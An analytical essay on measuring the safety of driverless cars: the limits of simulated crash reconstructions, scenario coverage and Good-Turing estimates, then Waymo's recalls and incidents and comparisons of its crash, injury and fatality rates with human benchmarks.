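Because crashes are rare, analysts also use records of past ones. They can reconstruct a crash between human drivers in a simulator, replace one of the drivers with the automated car, and see whether the crash still happens. When a safety driver takes over during a road test, they can use a similar simulation to estimate what the car would have done otherwise. Both results are counterfactual, so analysts have no real outcome to compare them with.

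When a real crash is simulated again with an automated car, small assumptions can decide whether the collision still happens. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the automated car reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops after about 21 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. If the road was wetter than the analysts assumed and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 26 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. A reaction that takes 0.4 seconds longer on the dry road also ends in a collision. The police report may record that the road was damp, but it won't include the braking limit, and it can't show when a sensor the original car didn't have would have detected the pedestrian.

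The other people involved might also have acted differently. A pedestrian who sees a car braking early may stop, step back or run. Salako and Muhammad, whose method of counting a monitor's errors relies on similar reconstructions, acknowledge that such reconstructions may not give a definitive result. Analysts can repeat the reconstruction with different assumptions about braking, detection and how the pedestrian reacts, and report how often the car avoids the crash. This gives a range of outcomes, but the range depends on which assumptions they think to vary.

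Even with better models, a set of reconstructed human crashes would still cover only situations in which human drivers crashed. A car that avoids nine in ten of those crashes could still be more dangerous than a human driver if, for example, it sometimes brakes hard for a shadow on the motorway and is hit from behind. People rarely brake for shadows, so crash records would include few such cases to reconstruct.

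## Whether tests can cover the situations a system will meet

Tests can reveal a car's failures only in situations that testers thought to include or that arose by chance. Testers therefore usually work from a scenario catalogue, which lists kinds of situations and the quantities that vary within each, such as speeds and distances. They then report how much of the catalogue they have covered.

### Building a scenario catalogue

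Some catalogues start from data, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes three common sources. Crash reports show what each driver was doing just before a collision, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used them to list typical pre-crash situations. Detailed maps supply types of junction, and dashcam recordings supply road layouts and the movements of other road users. Each source has gaps. For example, crash reports describe the failures of human drivers, and recordings mostly show uneventful driving.

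Other catalogues start from a model of the road environment. Testers list its elements, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road users, and write rules for combining them. A program then generates the combinations, which can include situations that nobody has recorded, but only ones made from the listed elements.

Experts can also list the skills a driver needs. For the Michigan group's competency test, Liu and colleagues take a library of basic skills and keep those the car needs in its operational design domain. Each skill becomes a scenario with a few variables. For a cut-in, these are the gap between the cars and their difference in speed when the other car starts to move over. Recorded driving shows which values occur on real roads, and the group leaves out cases in which no car could avoid a collision.

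A coverage figure is the share of scenarios in a catalogue that testers have run. If they have run 190 of 200 scenarios, coverage is 95%. But the ten untested scenarios might make up 30% of driving, in which case the tests cover only 70% of what the car will meet. If the catalogue has no entry for school buses, neither figure reflects that gap. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the car passed or how many variants of each scenario the testers ran.

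### How quickly combinations multiply

Suppose the outcome of a merge onto a main road depends on ten factors, including the speeds of three vehicles, the gaps between them, the light and the road surface. With five values for each factor, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or 9,765,625. At one minute per simulation, one computer would need almost 19 years to run them all. Track testers running 20 a day would need more than 1,300 years. Two more factors with five values each would multiply the total by 25, to 244 million combinations for a single road layout.

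A grid with five values per factor is also coarse. In Salako and Muhammad's made-up log, the monitor handled one case correctly and a very similar one wrongly. Tests at only five distances would probably miss such a difference.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are necessary, and a few dozen are usually enough. This works well for faults that depend on two factors. But 40 such tests cover at most 32% of the three-way combinations and 6.4% of the four-way ones, and a crash may well require a particular combination of speed, gap, road surface and light.

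### When two situations count as one

Testers can reply that most of these combinations amount to the same situation for the car. For example, a vehicle that has already turned off the road shouldn't affect how the car merges. Li and colleagues describe a case from their earlier work on DoppelTest, a tool that generates traffic scenarios. Of 330 generated scenarios, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that had no bearing on what the car should do. Counting 52 separate problems would have overstated the number thirteenfold, and the 278 scenarios without accidents may contain as many repeats.

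Li and colleagues also show how equivalence could reduce the number of tests needed. In their merge scenario, another car approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle blocks the lane beyond the merge. They use the test car's acceleration and braking to calculate the smallest gaps that still allow it to merge safely. A car that merges safely with those gaps should also manage with larger ones, so a few tests near the limit could replace all the easier ones.

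Test results can be extended to untested situations only if the driving software is consistent in two ways. If it passes a hard case, it must also pass easier versions of it, which Li and colleagues call rationality. If it completes a manoeuvre safely, it must also do so when it starts from any point along the way, which they call determinacy. They tested eight openly available driving programs in simulation and found that five weren't rational. None was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking.

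Some of the inconsistencies were large. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it began braking at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 metres per second. LMDrive, an AI-based program, merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

Commercial robotaxi software may be much more consistent than these programs, but a developer who counts one pass as many has to show that it is. The Michigan competency test makes a similar assumption, because Liu and colleagues treat a pass as covering a neighbourhood of similar cases, which is smaller for harder cases. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure in that neighbourhood to zero. In Li and colleagues' tests, all four AI-based programs sometimes failed an easier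 case after passing a harder one. In the scenario types where this happened, it affected between 1.7% and 7.3% of cases. A confidence level calculated with the probability of hidden failure set to zero would be too high for such programs.

Passing a test may also be very weak evidence that a car drives safely. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and collide only if their distances from the merge differ by no more than 10 metres. If testers choose the difference at random, up to 100 metres either way, a car that ignores all other traffic passes 90% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore want tests that the car will fail unless it changes its speed.

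### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. It classifies situations by whether developers know about them and whether the system is hazardous in them.

| | System is safe | System is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the situation | Confirm by testing, and again after changes | Improve the system or restrict its use |
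| Developers don't know the situation | No harm, but no evidence of safety either | Search for it by varied testing and monitoring in service |

When testers discover an unknown hazard, it becomes a known one, and a successful fix makes the situation safe. The aim is to make the remaining risk from known and unknown hazards acceptably small, since nobody can show that it is zero.

Catalogue coverage describes only known situations. Liu and colleagues use their competency test for these, and they use the Driving Intelligence Test, which takes place in a simulated town, to look for "unknown unsafe" events. The town can produce unexpected combinations, as it did when Autoware got stuck at the roundabout, but only of things that its designers put in. If its traffic lights always work, no amount of simulated driving will include lights that have failed in a power cut.

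### Estimating what has not yet turned up

Testers can't list unknown situations, but they can estimate how often new ones will appear. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. In the Good-Turing method, testers divide the number of event types seen exactly once by the total number of events seen. The result is an estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new type.

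Suppose a fleet has logged 12,000 unusual events, and analysts have sorted them into types, 60 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a type not in the log is 60/12,000, or 0.5%. If one event is removed from the log at random, this is the chance that its type appears nowhere else in the log. The next event on the road is in almost the same position, since it is compared with 12,000 logged events rather than 11,999.

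If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n events is Σ npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that an event's type does not appear among n − 1 other events.

A large fleet can often meet new types of event even if they make up only 0.5% of the unusual events it encounters. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. If a fleet that size met one unusual event per 1,000 miles, it would log 2,000 a week, and about ten would be of a new type.

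If another 30 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.7%. The definition of a type affects the estimate more than this margin of error does. Analysts who separate mattresses from ladders will have many more types seen once than those who file both under "object on road". The estimate also does not measure harm, since the next new type could be a harmless parade float or an invisible trench.

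Good-Turing estimation also assumes that events are independent and that their mix stays the same. The mix changes when a system moves to a new city or when an enemy deliberately creates new situations. Events that come in bursts are not independent. For example, dark traffic lights may be absent from a log for months and then appear hundreds of times in one evening. The estimate is based on types seen exactly once, so such a burst doesn't raise it, even though nothing earlier in the log indicated that the burst would happen.

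### Many rare surprises, or ordinary crashes

The safety engineer Koopman has argued that types of surprise that are each very rare may together dominate the risk, because there are so many of them. Statisticians call this a heavy tail. In the invented example below, two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles, but one fleet faces ten types of surprise and the other faces 100,000. Each fleet drives 30 million test miles, and its engineers then fix every type they have seen.

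| | Ten types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| How often each type occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Expected surprises during testing | 30 | 30 |
| Typical Good-Turing estimate afterwards | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| Share of the original risk left after the fixes | 5% | 99.97% |

Testing and fixing removes almost all the danger when there are ten types of surprise, but the same work makes a fleet hardly any safer when there are 100,000. Engineers see the same number of surprises during testing in both cases, so they can't use that number to tell which fleet has the heavy tail, but they can use the share of types seen only once. Koopman's argument is therefore partly testable, though only by people with access to a fleet's logs.

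Liu and colleagues cite evidence that seems to point the other way. They write that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should check basic competence as well as extreme cases. Their source, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), doesn't give that figure directly. It reports that about 5% of the automated-vehicle crashes happened near work zones or earlier traffic incidents, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both from 100% leaves about 93%, which may be where the claim comes from.

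The figure is weak evidence against a heavy tail. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved cars with driver assistance, in which a person is responsible for the driving. Crash databases record weather and roadworks but have no category for situations the software's designers failed to foresee, so a strange crash on a dry, sunny street would count as ordinary. The heavy-tail argument is also about total risk, which depends on severity as well as frequency, and 94% of the crashes caused minor injuries or none.

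Work zones and earlier incidents also accounted for a larger share of the automated-vehicle crashes than of the human ones, 5% compared with 1.3%. These are shares of crashes, so we can't tell whether the risk there is higher without knowing how many miles were driven in such places. Liu and colleagues' practical advice is better supported than the statistic, since a car that can't handle everyday traffic is dangerous regardless of its rare failures.

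### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Any expert would put this situation in a test catalogue, but Waymo's cars still failed in it, for a reason that would have been hard to list. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the problem to a feature meant to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on before it switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

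Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025. By Waymo's account, the fault came with a software release a month later, so none of those miles could have revealed it. A test with a stopped school bus might also have missed it, unless the software happened to predict that the bus would move.

Waymo replaced the software in November 2025, but the incidents continued. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered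 no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

The morning was clear and dry, so a crash would have been classed as happening in ordinary conditions. The failure was still unexpected, and it came from a person's mistake, which tests of the driving software alone would not cover.

### A power cut and common-mode failure

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that videos showed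 cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused the service.

This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause stopped many cars. Such a failure can happen even if every car works as designed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 cars share a team of assistants who can answer 50 requests a minute. Normally each car asks once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute. In a power cut, each moving car asks once every ten minutes, so the fleet starts making 100 requests a minute. The queue grows until 500 cars are standing still, each waiting about ten minutes for an answer. A test with 100 cars or fewer would show no delay. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and had worked in smaller outages.

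The 7,000 crossings all took place in one city during one outage, so they amount to a single trial of how the fleet copes with a large power cut, and the fleet failed that trial. If they had been independent trials without a failure, the rule of three would have put the failure probability below about 1 in 2,300 at 95% confidence.

### Surprises that are still arriving

New problems have continued to appear. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo decided on a recall four days later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 driving systems, the earliest produced in March 2022. In another 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that Waymo's software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed.

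These cases support part of Koopman's argument, since unforeseen failures were still turning up well after 100 million miles. They don't show that such failures cause most of the harm. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus recall, and the car in the flood was empty. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, a situation that every catalogue of test scenarios should include. A few publicized cases aren't enough to determine how much of the total risk comes from surprises and how much from familiar situations. That would require the fleet's crash rates and a count of all serious failures, sorted by whether the developer had foreseen them.

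Waymo first responded to the flood and the construction zones by narrowing the operational design domain. It stopped operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving until new software was ready. Such restrictions can protect passengers within hours, long before anyone has tested a fix. They work for hazards that an operator can foresee from a weather forecast or a map, but a power cut may begin when hundreds of cars are already on the road.

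## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has driven more miles without a human driver than any other company that publishes its mileage. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's researchers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, have each compared the fleet's crashes with those of human drivers. Both found that the fleet had far fewer crashes per mile, but their estimates differ, largely because they used different human crash rates for comparison.

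### Waymo's own comparison

The main peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano and colleagues took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, sorted them into eleven types, and compared the rate of each type with the rate for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (95% interval: 87% to 99%). They also had 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag went off (95% interval: 76% to 98%).

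Waymo (2026) released newer figures on 24 September, using the same methods and covering 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo gives each result as both a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, so readers can calculate the underlying counts. For example, it reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94.82% reduction, which implies that Waymo's cars had 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58.

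| | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals in the table are calculated by treating Waymo's crashes as a Poisson process and the benchmark as exact. The fleet would have three or fewer serious crashes only 2.5% of the time if its true average over this distance were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if the average were 0.62. Dividing these limits by the benchmark's 58 crashes gives a range of 1% to 15% of the human rate.

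The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Over this distance, human drivers would be expected to have 404 injury crashes at intersections and 93 with pedestrians, while Waymo's cars had 15 and 7. The reduction in rear-end injury crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88, so these crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

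### Three serious crashes

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on one crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Earlier releases were based on the same number of crashes.

| Data up to | Million miles | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 221 | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The percentage rose because the fleet drove another 100 million miles without another serious crash. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over that distance, so the result is good evidence even though the fleet's crash count is small.

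However, the count may still rise, because Waymo includes a crash only once a police report confirms a death or an incapacitating injury. If Waymo can't get the report before publication, it marks the crash "unknown". The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. A fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo car that had stopped at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

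Waymo reported at least three more crashes with serious injuries soon after the data ended. In July, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo taxi, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The Machine Record also lists a September crash in Los Angeles, in which an SUV driving the wrong way hit a Waymo car, and an October crash in Atlanta, in which a speeding car hit another vehicle and then a stationary Waymo.

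If police reports confirm all four crashes, which other drivers apparently started, the fleet's count of serious crashes will be seven. At the fleet's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, human drivers would have had about 72 serious crashes over the same distance by the end of October. The fleet would then have had about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and its share of the human figure would have risen from 5% to 10%.

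### The Insurance Institute's study

In *Rise of the machines* (July 2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made a separate comparison for IIHS. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with highly automated cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

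Companies had to report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both. Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered 50 million miles, were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes.

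Driverless vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a 68% reduction (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, based on 14 crashes. The results varied a good deal by city.

| | Million driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
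| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times the human rate |

The intervals by city again assume the human crash rate is known exactly. Two crashes in Austin are too few to tell whether the fleet there was much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, so the earlier Austin figure was probably due to chance.

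Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked how often the records mentioned police involvement. It was 68% for crashes they had marked yes, 42% for maybe and 16% for no. They took this as a sign that their method was conservative, but applying those percentages to the crashes in each group gives about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's crash rate in the same proportion would only change the estimated reduction from 68% to about 64%.

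The study also found no sign that other drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars more often than into the back of human-driven cars, a worry with cautious cars because they might brake unexpectedly. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more, which is a smaller reduction than for other types of crash. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did.

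### What federal crash reports leave out

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised operation. They also found duplicate reports, vague or redacted descriptions, and injury categories that don't match those in police records. A change in June 2025 raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, which should remove many trivial cases.

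Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found other ways to misread the same data. Waymo enters "none" as the operator type for its driverless cars, while Cruise, a rival that stopped operating in 2023, entered a remote operator, so searching for "none" to find driverless crashes returns almost only Waymo's. Towing is also a poor measure of severity, because companies tow automated vehicles that can't resume driving by themselves, however slight the damage. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159, even though the automated vehicle was usually the one hit.

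### How a human benchmark is built

Both benchmarks divide the number of human-driven vehicles in police-reported crashes by the number of miles people drove. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Most crashes involving a small fleet include only one of its cars, with the other vehicle belonging to someone else, so each adds one crashed vehicle to the fleet's count. If analysts compared the fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure, it would look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as average even if its cars crashed as often as everyone else's.

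People usually have fewer crashes per mile on freeways, so including freeway miles would lower the human benchmark. Both studies leave those miles out because Waymo's driverless cars did little or no freeway driving. Their results therefore don't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

Under-reporting and location explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68 to account for these crashes, while IIHS removes minor crashes from Waymo's record. The table shows the IIHS benchmarks with Waymo's correction applied. All figures are injury crashes per million miles of human driving.

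| | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for under-reporting | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, under-reporting explains nearly all of the difference, though the close match must be partly luck because the two studies cover different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark remains 3.6 times as high as IIHS's. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used local crash data and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo's method probably reflects its cars' driving conditions better, but the result depends on how well the weighting works.

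One way to test this is to use the least favourable combination. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the uncorrected IIHS figure. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because it compares Waymo's nearly complete crash reports with incomplete ones from a wider, quieter area. Since Waymo's rate is still well below that figure, the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

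Across all cities, the drop in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82% without the correction for under-reporting. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it can't have inflated the reductions in those crashes.

Differences in the time of day are harder to correct for. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but official mileage figures for an area don't show when people drove. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. This may be because Waymo's cars drive more at night. If so, a benchmark that ignores the time of day is too strict on them.

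Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they reflect how people drive on average. That is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes the fleet prevents. The new UN rules refer to a competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than either study uses. Nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

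Driverless cars could also be compared with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used data on Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often per mile as human drivers. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless pilot miles. Waymo maintains that there are still no public data on taxi and ride-hail drivers that cover a wide range of crash outcomes.

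### Whether to count fault

Neither benchmark accounts for fault. If another car hits a stationary vehicle, the crash counts whether that vehicle is a Waymo or has a human driver. Removing such crashes from only one side would make the comparison unfair.

Waymo would probably compare better with human drivers if analysts counted only the crashes to which each was the main contributor. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. If human drivers are the main contributors in half of their crashes, Waymo's rate of such crashes is about 90% lower. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and also found many serious mistakes by other drivers.

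But the companies supply the descriptions behind these judgements. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model reached that conclusion in only seven of them. A human reader might do better, but would still be relying on the same one-sided accounts.

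Insurance claims are a partly independent check, since a liability claim depends on whether the insured party may have to pay. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers of recent car models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

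### Objections to the record

Driverless fleets have fewer injury crashes partly because many of the cars are empty and have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Six of the 31 crashes with empty cars caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with occupied cars. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as the others, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Across several companies, Jang found that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone.

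Waymo says that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside the car. The reduction in airbag deployments is 82%, the same as for injuries, which is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injuries. Running cars empty also prevents real injuries, since there is no one inside to be hurt. But to know the risk of a ride, a passenger needs the injury rate for occupied cars, and Waymo doesn't publish separate mileage for those.

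Another objection is that city streets have not become safer. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and that deaths rose from 26 to 27. It puts the increase in injuries at 2.6%, but its own figures give 0.4%. Mileage figures from IIHS and Waymo together show that the fleet drove at most 51 million miles in the Bay Area in 2025. At Waymo's own rates, that much driving would have prevented at most about 200 police-reported injury crashes, or several per cent of the city's total. Changes in traffic, policing or street design could easily hide an effect of that size. The city's totals are therefore weak evidence against Waymo's crash rates, though the fleet had not produced a visible drop in those totals.

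The fleet's effect on a city's crashes also depends on how much human driving it replaces. If Waymo's cars have 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, they add crashes whenever fewer than 18% of their miles replace human driving. Waymo uses the wrong condition when it argues that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause more crashes overall. A taxi that takes people off buses and drives empty between trips could increase a city's crashes even though it is much safer per mile. It seems unlikely that so few of Waymo's miles replace car trips, but the crash record doesn't show how many do.

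Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, the transport journalist Hawkins reported in March 2026. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) summarises incidents in San Francisco and Dallas, including interference with emergency services and injuries to test drivers from sudden braking. A car that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without hitting anyone, and crash rates leave out such harm. They also leave out most of the disruption from the San Francisco power cut.

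Both studies also depend on Waymo for mileage and for descriptions of the crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of every crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they can't independently check the miles. Concealing a serious crash would be harder than misstating mileage, because police, hospitals and other drivers would usually know about the crash, and the company would be breaking a federal order. Still, Cruise failed to fully report a crash in which its car had dragged a pedestrian, and reached a settlement with NHTSA over that failure in 2024.

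Finally, the record combines many software versions. An average over 271 million miles could hide a fault in the latest version for some time, especially one that rarely causes crashes.

### Deaths

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would have died over 271 million miles of human driving. At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. The 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumed no deaths.

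In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and killed one person, according to Humanoid Liability. Police arrested the Tesla's driver. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, near Phoenix, as it was slowing to turn right and giving way to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit and killed the motorcyclist and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025). Waymo reported that its car was travelling at 8 mph (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*).

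The Waymo does not appear to have caused the death in either case. Both deaths still count in a comparison that ignores fault, because human crash records also include drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light.

The figure of three deaths isn't quite the right benchmark for these two crashes, because it counts people killed, while the Waymo record counts cars involved, and a fatal crash between two cars involves both. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

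If Waymo's fleet has been involved in only two fatal crashes, that is a third of the number expected at the human rate. The 95% interval runs from 4% to 121% of the human rate, so the fleet could be far less deadly than human drivers or slightly more so. A fleet with the human rate would be involved in two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time.

The true benchmark may also be lower than six, because Waymo's cars seem to do more of their driving on slow streets than human drivers do, and crashes there are less likely to kill. In the IIHS study, almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If the benchmark were four, two fatal crashes would be unremarkable.

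Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It cites instead simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In these simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results have the same weaknesses as other reconstructions.

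The uncertainty about deaths may shrink soon. The upper end of the interval would fall below the IIHS benchmark at about 330 million total miles if there were no more fatal crashes, or at about 400 million if there were one more. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so it could reach either total within a year of the latest data.

Fatal crashes also make up an unusually large share of Waymo's serious crashes. Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious, so the two fatal crashes should be among the three serious ones it counted in San Francisco and Phoenix. Among human drivers, only about one serious crash in ten is fatal, judging by the IIHS and Waymo benchmarks. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have fallen by the same 95% as serious crashes.

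### Fleets with less data

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in 2025, at first with an employee in the car. By late July 2026, its cars had driven about 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Electrek. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about 16 hours.

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 in 380,000 miles. A fleet with the same rate would have no injury crashes over that distance 29% of the time. Even if Tesla had none in 380,000 miles, it could rule out only rates above 7.9 per million miles, more than twice the benchmark. To show that its cars match human drivers on injury crashes, Tesla would need to drive about 920,000 miles without one. For serious crashes, it would need almost 18 million miles without one.

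Tesla's driverless record is too short to show whether its cars are less safe than Waymo's. Miles driven with an employee on board can't substitute for driverless miles, because the employee may have prevented crashes. Waymo's miles can't either, since the two companies use different sensors and software.

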